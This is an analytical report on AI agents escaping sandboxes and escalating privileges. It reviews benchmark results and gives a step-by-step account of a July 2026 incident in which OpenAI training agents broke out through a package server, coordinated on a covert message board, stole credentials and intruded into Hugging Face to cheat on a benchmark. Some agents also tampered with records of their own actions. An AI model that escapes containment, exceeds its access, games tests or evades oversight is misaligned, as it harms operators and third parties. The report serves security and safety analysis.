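A perfect score shows that a model can find and use a known weakness when there is one. All 18 weaknesses were already public, and some scenarios run kernels from 2016. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says that every breakout in the original tests used a previously disclosed weakness. In the route model's terms, the researchers set the chance that a route exists to 1 and measured the chance that an attempt succeeds. None of the scenarios is a well-configured, fully patched container, so the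 benchmark can't show how often an agent would escape from one.

Accidental weaknesses are common too, even in sandboxes built by specialists. While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended ways out. In two, the model logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with a default password or a publicly known key. In the other two, it used a kernel flaw that was easier to exploit than the planted one. The researchers closed these routes before release, but they had the advantage of reading transcripts of models trying to escape.

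### Gaining root on a Linux machine

An agent may also need to raise its rights on an ordinary machine where it has a restricted account. Happe and colleagues at TU Wien built an early test of this with 12 Linux scenarios, each with one planted weakness. The agent starts with a low-privilege account and tries to become root. The weaknesses are mostly bad settings and careless passwords. In one scenario, the root password is "root". In another, a scheduled job runs a file as root, but the ordinary user can edit that file.

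*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) reports the early results. GPT-4-turbo solved 33% of the scenarios without hints and 67% with a one-line hint about where to look. A professional penetration tester, whose job is to break into systems with permission, solved 75% without hints and 91% with them. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, solved none without hints and 17% with them.

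Probst and colleagues then studied why small models fail. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each solved 8% of the scenarios on their own. With hints and several aids, such as a step in which the model analyzes each command's output before acting again, both solved 67%. With the aids but no hints, both solved only 17%. This suggests that the models struggled more with finding a weakness than with exploiting it.

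The models often missed simple things. Without hints, none of them searched files for passwords, a standard check for human testers. In one scenario, every model listed the program that would have given it root but then spent its time on others that were useless. GPT-4-turbo began by examining the machine systematically, while Llama 3.1 8B tried commands at random and repeated many of them.

Newer models have largely overcome these problems. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times on each of the same 12 scenarios. Opus 4.7 gained root access in all 120 runs within 20 rounds, where a round is one model response and the commands it issues. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 52.5% of its runs within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60, so a long-running agent could make up for much of its lack of skill by continuing to try.

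A very small model can also learn the skill. Normann and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on randomly generated practice machines whose passwords, programs and file locations differed from those in the test. Its success rate within 20 rounds rose from 40.8% to 93.3%. Training cost about $121, and the model runs on a single consumer graphics card. Each success cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with nearly 18 cents for Opus 4.7.

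All eight of the trained model's failures were in one scenario, where the agent's account could control Docker. The researchers had deliberately left this kind of weakness out of the training. The model noticed the access every time and usually became root inside a container it had started, but it could not use that to become root on the host. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the special training, solved the scenario in all ten runs. Training on a few kinds of weakness therefore taught the small model to recognize new examples of those kinds, but helped it much less with an unfamiliar kind.

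These results mean that a restricted account on a carelessly configured machine no longer reliably stops a capable agent that tries to get past it. They don't show whether such an agent would succeed on a machine without a planted weakness.

### Testing systems with no planted weakness

Anthropic has tested Mythos Preview on software with standard defenses switched on. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two to four Linux kernel flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user root access. Such exploits could also threaten containers, because a program in a container uses the host's kernel, but the container's filter may block the system calls that an exploit needs.

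The defenses stopped some attacks. Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor that let a program inside the virtual machine write to the host's memory. The model could use this flaw to crash the host but failed to build a working escape.

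Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes the test that most resembles an agent trying to leave a well-maintained sandbox. An engineer at the security company told GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of the virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox. After each success, he improved the setup and let the agent try again.

| Setup | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
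| Debian 12, an older but supported version of Linux | A kernel flaw published weeks earlier | Host froze after about an hour |
| Same, with the kernel updated | One published flaw and one that its maintainers had fixed without a security notice | Escape |
| Same, with the virtual machine software rebuilt from the newest source | Three zero-days and one flaw not yet fixed in Debian | Escape |
| Firecracker | Kernel flaws already fixed in the newest source | Host froze, no escape |

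Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attempt only froze the host. The engineer thought the agent would have succeeded with more work.

The agent had several advantages over an ordinary confined agent. It started on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, because the engineer expected crashes. The host ran with some processor protections switched off. The engineer restarted the machine whenever it froze, which nobody would do for an overnight agent. The results come from a single computer and too few attempts to estimate a success rate. Even so, the agent worked for about 12 hours with little guidance and found previously unknown flaws in software the engineer had just updated.

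Some of the agent's attempts failed because of restrictions unrelated to the flaws it had found, which shows how a minimal setup helps. It found a memory flaw in the code that draws the virtual machine's screen, but could not use it because the virtual machine had no display. It also reached a printing service that ran as root on the host, but a Linux security feature blocked that service from accessing the files the agent needed.

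Slow updates helped the agent more than any single flaw did. Debian 12 still shipped a networking library with a known weakness, partly because the library's developers had not labeled one of their fixes as a security fix. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how researchers exploited a similar delay. They noticed that UTM, a program for running virtual machines on Apple devices, included an outdated version of the virtual machine software QEMU. They asked Claude to look for both new flaws and ones fixed since that version, and after a few more prompts it found a way to escape the virtual machine.

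Firecracker has since failed as well, though under unusual conditions. In October, security researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the host kernel's networking code that lets a program inside a microVM attack the host. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that Yibelo found it through a bounty program run by cloud company Vercel, which paid $50,000. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, a later exploit used the flaw to run code as root on a Firecracker host. Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol, but a human researcher led the project, so it is weak evidence about what an agent would do alone. The team also ran Firecracker without its jailer, a component that limits what an attacker can do after taking over the monitor. Amazon said the flaw did not affect its own services.

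Tests like these are rare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on the security of the environments where agents run, and put only six in the category that measures whether agents can break out of their limits or subvert them. The review also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with access-control systems on a shared benchmark. An operator choosing between a hardened container, gVisor and a microVM has good theoretical reasons to prefer the microVM, but little evidence of how much longer it would withstand attacks by a current model.

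If the overnight agent runs in a plain Docker container with excess privileges or an old kernel, the company should assume that a leading model could get out if it tried. A patched microVM would be much harder to escape, although the direct evidence is mainly one failed attempt by one model. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment each time. Both measures reduce its chances of building an exploit over many hours, but a time limit conflicts with the purpose of running it overnight.

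Even a perfect microVM protects only the boundary between the agent and its host. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July first reached the internet by exploiting the package server, which they were allowed to contact. The overnight agent could get out in a similar way by exploiting a flaw in its proxy, which a stronger sandbox would not fix.

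## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, step by step

OpenAI's agents got out in July through a server running Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and delivers software packages. OpenAI ran it so that agents in closed containers could install software without contacting public registries. The containers had no internet connection, but the server needed one to fetch packages, and every agent could send it requests. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been using the server for other purposes since at least April 20, when one first wrote a file there.

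### Early attempts in May and June

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried server-side request forgery, which means getting a server to make a network request on an attacker's behalf. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file on the package server.

Four days later, an agent that was missing a protein database file reasoned that another agent might have it, and asked for it in a note on the server. Other agents found notes like this on May 13 and added their own. By May 26, agents had used request forgery to reach the internet, partly using what they had read in the notes.

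In an unrelated experiment, OpenAI had given agents a controlled route to the web. On May 26, without exploiting a software flaw, the agents found six Hugging Face tokens that users had left exposed, used them to create a repository, and built a relay on Hugging Face's servers that let them reach other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but agents were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts six weeks before it.

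On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym took over the package server. They used a previously unknown flaw in how it checked login tokens to turn the ordinary credential they all shared into an administrator's. They then installed plugins that let them run commands on the server, and kept this access until July 4.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and learned about the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the server on July 4, and this time OpenAI found the takeover. It rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send.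 Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

### Out of the test and into Hugging Face

The new restrictions held for less than two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6. Just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), an agent opened a public bug-tracking page through the rebuilt server. The agents had found another flaw that JFrog did not know about.

The rebuild had also erased the old message board. Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that it could create folders on the server and that other agents could see the folder names. It put a request for help in a folder name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. Wijk and colleagues found that this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so removing the shared credential had not prevented it.

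On July 9, two agents independently gained root on the virtual machine running their containers. The second tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out through the package server instead. Breaking out of the container was therefore not enough to get online, and it wasn't necessary either, since other agents had got online the day before without doing so.

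The agents then set up a base outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud company Modal had left an application for running CyberGym tests open to the internet without a login. The agents ran their own code on it and gained root access inside the customer's container, though Modal's own platform was not affected. They also stored data and tools in an account at a file storage service, which OpenAI does not name, using a credential they had found in a public archive of pasted text.

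On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The tokens let the agents upload files to Hugging Face as ordinary users, but gave them no control over its servers.

Early on July 11, the same agent exploited the way Hugging Face automatically opens uploaded datasets to show previews. It built a dataset that caused one of the company's servers to return some of the server's own files, including working credentials. At about 16:00, another agent ran commands on one of the workers, the containers that process datasets. It used template injection, in which a program treats text supplied by a user as instructions.

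Agents then installed a small remote-control program and eventually ran code on 41 workers. One agent used a worker's access rights to gain root on the machine running that worker. Shortly before midnight, it read a stored key that gave it administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together). Early on July 12, less than 13 hours after the first command on a single worker, agents started a container in another cluster with full access to its host machine.

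With this access, the agents collected keys for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They connected their base at Modal to the private network and downloaded four private code repositories. They also forged a token with Hugging Face's signing material and used it to download a private 731-megabyte file of CyberGym data. On July 13, an agent changed a private code repository and triggered its automated build system, but the change never reached a release.

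The agents do not seem to have been trying to do damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira as saying that whenever the agent sent a destructive request to a cloud service, it asked only for a simulation.

The attack lost most of its strength at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process killed them, but do not know why. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

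### What each step needed

In the table, "found credential" covers both keys that people had left in public and keys that agents took from machines they had already entered.

| Date | Step | What it needed | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Build the message board | Open service | Agents could see folders that others created |
| July 8–9 | Reach the internet | Zero-day | Server-side request forgery |
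| July 9 | Set up an outside base | Open service, found credential | Application without a login; exposed storage credential |
| July 10 | Act as Hugging Face users | Found credentials | Tokens in a public dataset |
| July 11 | Read files on Hugging Face's servers | Zero-day | File disclosure |
| July 11 | Run commands there | Zero-day | Template injection |
| July 11–12 | Gain root and administrator-level access | Found credentials | Keys and excess rights on the workers |
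| July 12–13 | Copy private code and data | Found credentials | Keys from inside the clusters |
| July 13 | Take over OpenAI's package server | Zero-day | Unsafe deserialization |
| July 19 | Gain root on an OpenAI machine | Known flaw | Published kernel flaw |
| July 19 | Administer an OpenAI cluster | Found credential | Leftover signing key |

Outside evidence supports the entries about the package server. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for the repaired version list eight separate flaws credited to OpenAI, although OpenAI may have found some of them itself during its investigation. The two flaws at Hugging Face were in the company's own data processing, and they count as zero-days here because Hugging Face apparently learned of them from the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the repair, but the company could not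 yet name the attacker or the model.

The agents used the zero-days to get through OpenAI's network limits, Hugging Face's data processing, and the package server's login system. Most of the other steps relied on keys or services that somebody had left exposed.

### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

The agents also attacked their hosts. From July 9, one of them exploited a zero-day in the package server to replace a trusted test program with its own version, in an attempt to get its assigned target to load it. The replacement worked, but OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran the new version. On July 13, agents took over the server through unsafe deserialization, a flaw in which a program runs code hidden in stored data when it turns that data back into working objects. They stole the key that the server used to sign login tokens and made themselves an administrator's token.

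On July 19, agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure in two ways. In one, they saw that their host machine ran a Linux kernel version with a recently published flaw. They downloaded the public exploit, adapted it to that machine and gained root access outside their container, then moved on to connected systems. In the other, agents based on a different unreleased model found the stolen signing key, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of the package server that anyone could read. They made a new administrator token, then gained full control of a cluster.

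Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret storage that day and created connections that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. At 17:34, one agent solved its ExploitGym task in the intended way. Responders began shutting the tests down three minutes later.

An alert about unusual requests had started the response around noon. At that point OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the two companies realized they were probably looking at the same incident.

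The kernel exploit took moderate skill, since somebody else had found the flaw and written the first exploit. An up-to-date kernel would have stopped it. The other takeover required the agents to recognize a key and some code that earlier agents had left behind, and a model unable to steal the key might still have been able to use it. Agents appear to have stolen the key on July 13, and OpenAI did not discover the theft until after the July 19 alert. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames OpenAI's cleanup for leaving the key behind, but the cleanup took place a week before the apparent theft.

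### How large the attack was

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions over four and a half days, with a peak on the third day. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered these actions from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used. The total therefore leaves out much of what agents did elsewhere, including inside OpenAI.

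Most of the recorded actions failed. Hugging Face told Fortune that agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones much faster. A human team with the same skill might have needed to choose its attempts more carefully.

The agents also duplicated a lot of work. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a threat intelligence company, describes 544 files that agents placed in two public repositories over eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12. The files contained dozens of families of tools, including four different remote-control programs. Sharing still helped the agents overall. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others.

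### If the agents had been worse hackers

Agents that could not find new flaws could still have built the message board, but they could not have reached the internet from it. The agent that tried and failed on May 8 was in roughly that position.

If the connection had been open by mistake, as it was in Anthropic's tests, weaker agents could have found the application at Modal and the 14 user tokens, and read or changed whatever those users' accounts allowed. The agents that used exposed tokens in May did something similar. But to get from a user's account to Hugging Face's servers, an agent had to find at least one flaw in how the company processed datasets, and no easier route is known.

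SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that after the first command ran on a worker, the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials, and that they used existing methods with new speed and autonomy. This is mostly right, although using those credentials also took some skill. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a worker and obtained the machine's credentials, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider access. An agent based on the internal model started from a similar position and found a way to gain root access.

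Because agents could copy the methods that others posted, only a few needed to be excellent hackers. Lowering the agents' average skill might therefore have made little difference, as long as one agent could still find the flaw. To prevent the attack by limiting skill, OpenAI would have needed to ensure that none of the tens of thousands of agents it launched could find it.

### If access had been tighter

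Cutting the package server off from the internet would have been the most useful change. OpenAI could have loaded it with a fixed collection of packages beforehand, though this would have been less convenient. An agent that took over the server would then have gained only a machine with no internet connection, however good it was at hacking. OpenAI has since removed the server from that research environment and now forbids both direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work.

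Horatau presents the incident as a failure of ordinary security engineering. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared, connected service. Horatau concludes that most of what looks like evidence of the models' abilities came from the combination of the model and its environment. The argument is strongest for the message board, which existed only because the agents shared a service.

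OpenAI's repairs in early July complicate this view. The company tightened access by removing the shared credential and closing the flaw the agents had used, but the agents got out again within two days. The repairs fixed particular weaknesses and left the server reachable and connected. An operator that only closes known holes is relying on its agents not being skilled enough to find new ones. Removing the connection would have blocked that route however skilled the agents were.

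Hugging Face could also have limited the damage. The workers that opened strangers' datasets held credentials and had access rights that led to their host machines. If the workers had held no useful keys and had run in stronger isolation, template injection would have given the agents little more than a temporary foothold. Cancelling the 14 exposed tokens would have helped less, because agents were already trying to open their own accounts, although Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots.

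A quicker response might have worked as well as either change. OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and it estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Stopping the ExploitGym run on June 27 would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after July 7. The staff would also have had to understand what the message board meant for later tests.

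Restricting the agents' access would also have been a more practical safeguard than relying on their lack of skill, because OpenAI could have disconnected its server without knowing how good they were at hacking. Relying on their lack of skill required an accurate estimate of the skills that the tests were meant to measure.

### The two models

Some agents in the attack were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on the internal model trained for persistence and collaboration. They all operated in the same environment, without the usual safeguards. The two models are similar in scale, but the internal model powered about 95% of the attacking agents.

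Agents based on it also did the most important work. According to OpenAI, they found the user tokens, were the first to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and carried out the main chain of the intrusion. The confirmed actions of Sol agents were smaller. The agent that ran code on a worker used a method that others had developed, and some other Sol agents used credentials to create a repository or copy a few rows of private data.

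The 95% figure alone is weak evidence of how the models differ, because OpenAI has not said how many agents of each kind it launched. The main set of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined allows a rough comparison. It accounts for well over 95% of the message board's activity and contains 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of about 700 attackers were Sol agents, about 35 of the 122 Sol agents, or 29%, joined the attack. The same calculation gives about 62% for the internal model.

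Hacking skill doesn't explain that gap very well, since an agent on the board could use credentials and exploits that others had already posted. Persistence or a stronger habit of collaboration would explain it better. But the two groups may also have been active at different times, and any agent that stopped before July 11 had little chance to join.

The division of labor also doesn't show that Sol was the weaker hacker. Only about a tenth of the agents on the board were Sol agents, so even if the two models were equally skilled, the other model's agents would often have made all the main discoveries because there were more of them.

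Models of similar scale can still differ in skill. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which called the second model "even more capable" than Sol. The later technical report still calls it highly capable but gives no test scores for comparing the two.

OpenAI trained the internal model while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet through the package server, so the model may also have learned in training that this server was a promising way out. If so, neither general hacking skill nor persistence would fully explain why its agents found the second route so soon after the rebuild.

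### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on ExploitGym by finding the solutions. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the only customer content Hugging Face found the agents had accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets.

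Wijk and colleagues give a different account of the main purpose. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the correct text without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each attempt and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. On this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. One coordinating agent also hoped that Hugging Face hosted the test targets, which would have let it replace them with easier ones.

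The agents were wrong to think the scorer would read the records. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI did not use a scorer that did so, which means an agent that had worked out the flag could have passed by submitting it. Those agents did not need to attack Hugging Face, even to cheat.

The outside investigators' explanation is more convincing for the agents that organized the attack. Wijk and colleagues could examine the agents' reasoning as well as their recorded actions, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from the actions alone. A stolen solution would also have been useless to an agent whose task was unsolvable. But about 700 agents were involved, and some had solvable tasks, so both motives were probably present. A file of solutions could interest an agent for either reason.

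The disagreement affects which precautions would have helped. Keeping the solutions off the internet would have removed the motive OpenAI describes, but agents looking for clues about the scorer would still have had a reason to break in. If OpenAI had told the agents how the test was scored, they might have cheated within the test.

### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. They say that, apart from exceptions they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

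The investigators could not run the internal model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them. Sol was one of the models under investigation, and these agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but are not confident they would have noticed. Some of the attacking agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small tests of this.

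The agreed scope covered June 26 to July 13, and almost all of the evidence dates from July 7 or later. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before its publication and did not check its claims. Hugging Face's logs provide a separate record of what happened on its servers, but the accounts of the May attempts and the July 19 escalation rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

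## Why benchmark success and real escalation differ

ExploitGym provides a known flaw, a practice copy of the program and a fresh target after a crash. The overnight agent would have none of these. Its proxy might have no usable flaw, taking control of the proxy might require many steps in a row, and a mistake could crash it or alert an administrator. But the agent would have all night, and it could target anything it can reach.

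*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives similar reasons for AISI's move from public CTFs to its cyber ranges: the CTFs were unrealistic and too simple, and they represented defensive monitoring poorly.

### Many steps in a row

Suppose the overnight agent needs ten steps to take over its proxy, each step works 80% of the time, and any failure ends the attempt. The chance that it finishes is

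0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. Long chains magnify small differences in skill. At 90% per step, the agent finishes 35% of the time, and at 95% it finishes 60% of the time. An examiner who tested each step separately would see only a modest rise from 80% to 95%, while the chance of completing the whole chain rose more than fivefold.

AISI's results show a gap of this kind. Six of its self-contained hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six every time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. On The Last Ones, the range with the 32-step attack on a company network, it succeeded in only 6 of 10 attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six long tasks every time but finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Besides having more steps, the range also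 takes longer. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for it, compared with 12 for the longest single task.

Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts in April and six of ten in May, after AISI received a newer version of the model. A small improvement per step could explain the rise. If every step were equally hard and allowed only one try, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish three attempts out of ten, and about 98% to finish six. Luck could also explain it, because there were only ten attempts each time.

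### Tests on whole networks

The Last Ones is a cyber range with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, AISI found that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. By the middle of the year, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete the range, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

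AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has no planted route to the goal. The table shows how many times a model completed each range.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
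| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur explains that the count for GPT-6 Astra excludes one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the result as evidence that the models can compromise a more secure network without human help. The simulated company does commercially sensitive research and has separate Windows login systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the network's protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on the machines. The agent started with a network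 connection but no login. Its goal was to recover the scrambled password stored for the research system's main administrator.

The agents had to form hypotheses about how the services worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

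Agents in Zero Energy have no guarantee that someone has planted a flaw, but the simulation is still easier than a real network in several ways. AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored logins because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The software was missing security updates from September onward. A misconfigured router also let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do once it is partly inside a network than of how it would get in.

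In other respects, a real network may be easier to attack. Zero Energy was small and had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most companies accumulate. Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told organizations that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some UK company networks on their own.

Tests on systems in actual use are much rarer. The ARTEMIS study of December 2025 took place on a live university network, where no examiner had planted a flaw. AISI also tried several models on its own cloud platform. For less than £150 in tokens, one of them found a five-step route that let an ordinary user get into other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is close to the overnight agent's position, because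 the attacker starts as a legitimate user with limited rights, but the models had been assigned to look for such a route.

Success rates are lower across a wider range of real software. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench's public flaws and completed every uninterrupted run of Zero Energy, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in a set based on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

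### Defenders and mistakes

AISI's range results all come from networks with no human defenders. Zero Energy's security software ran automatically, but no human or AI security team responded to what it detected. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh warning that the results do not show that a model "could evade a capable security operations team".

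In 20 experiments that set AI attackers against AI defenders on two simulated networks, the outcome depended on the network. All ten attacks on a company network compromised between 2 and 12 machines, whereas all ten on a military network failed or ended in a stalemate. Changing the defending model or the style of attack did not change this pattern. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the attackers used the defenders' management software to control the machines they had taken. An agent that captures a defensive tool with wide access can therefore use it as another route of attack.

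Monitoring also needs somebody who recognizes the problem and stops the run. At AISI, agents began taking unsanctioned actions on July 25. After an alert about unusual traffic on July 28, AISI ended all the runs involved and isolated their machines within an hour. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert on June 27 but let their run continue.

An agent can also ruin its own attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the token limit at first reduces the average number of tokens used per success, because attempts that would have run out get to finish. Past some point the average rises again, because more tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal error or are pursuing an approach that won't work. AISI still found large budgets worthwhile. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As in SandboxEscapeBench,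 the success rate rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the budget, so each gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last.

### More attempts and saved progress

An agent that fails at the ten-step chain may be able to start again. If every try has the same 10.7% chance and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.107)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

The calculation assumes that the agent can always try again after a failure. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of preventing further tries, because the proxy crashes for good or an administrator notices. The chance of success within 20 tries then falls from 90% to 54%, and unlimited tries would raise it only to about 55%.

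Keeping progress between tries has the opposite effect. If every failure sends the agent back to the first step, it needs an average of about 42 attempts at individual steps to complete the chain. If it can resume from the step where it failed, it needs an average of only 12.5. The agent is equally skilled at each step in both cases, but when it can resume, it doesn't have to repeat the steps that already worked.

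Separate agents can save progress in this way by leaving notes, as OpenAI's agents did in May. During AISI's July tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. The agents don't have to be based on the same model or intend to cooperate. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against a target.

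This is another reason for operators to start each unattended run in a fresh environment. In the ten-step example, an agent with nothing saved would need more than three times as many attempts at individual steps. A fresh sandbox doesn't help if the notes are stored somewhere else, as they were at OpenAI and on GitHub, which is a reason to also keep agents from writing to services that other agents can read.

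A long run also gives an agent time to look for the one weak service among many strong ones. If each service has an independent 2% chance of a weakness the agent can use, an agent that can reach 50 services has a 64% chance of finding a way in. On the open internet, an agent can reach far more. The research model in one of Anthropic's incidents scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into with basic techniques. A person would probably have found the search tedious, but it required little skill.

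If the overnight agent's allowlist has only one entry, the agent can reach very few services and would have almost nothing to search, even with the same number of hours. Limiting what an agent can reach therefore limits how much it gains from persistence, even if its operator doesn't know which service is weak.

### When there is nothing to find

When tries aren't independent, it is usually because they all target the same proxy, which is a simpler reason than shared notes. If the proxy has no flaw that the agent can use, all 20 tries fail, and any further tries would fail too.

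An average success rate can hide this. In each row of the table, a single try against a randomly chosen target succeeds about 11% of the time, but the effect of making 20 tries on the same target varies greatly from row to row.

| Targets | One try | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| All equally vulnerable | 11% | 90% |
| Half have no usable flaw, and the rest are equally vulnerable | 11% | 50% |
| About one in nine has a flaw that works every time, and the rest have none | 11% | 11% |

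In the second row, about 21% of tries against each vulnerable target succeed, so an agent that makes 20 tries will nearly always get into a vulnerable target but never into the others. After 20 failures, the chance that the target is vulnerable drops from 50% to less than 1%, so it would be sensible for the agent to stop or try something else.

In the Zero Energy result, the two newest models succeeded in 23 completed runs, all against the same network. These runs are strong evidence that this network had a way in and that these models could find it, but they can't show what share of well-secured networks have a way in. AISI would learn more about that share from one run on each of 23 different networks than from 23 runs on the same one.

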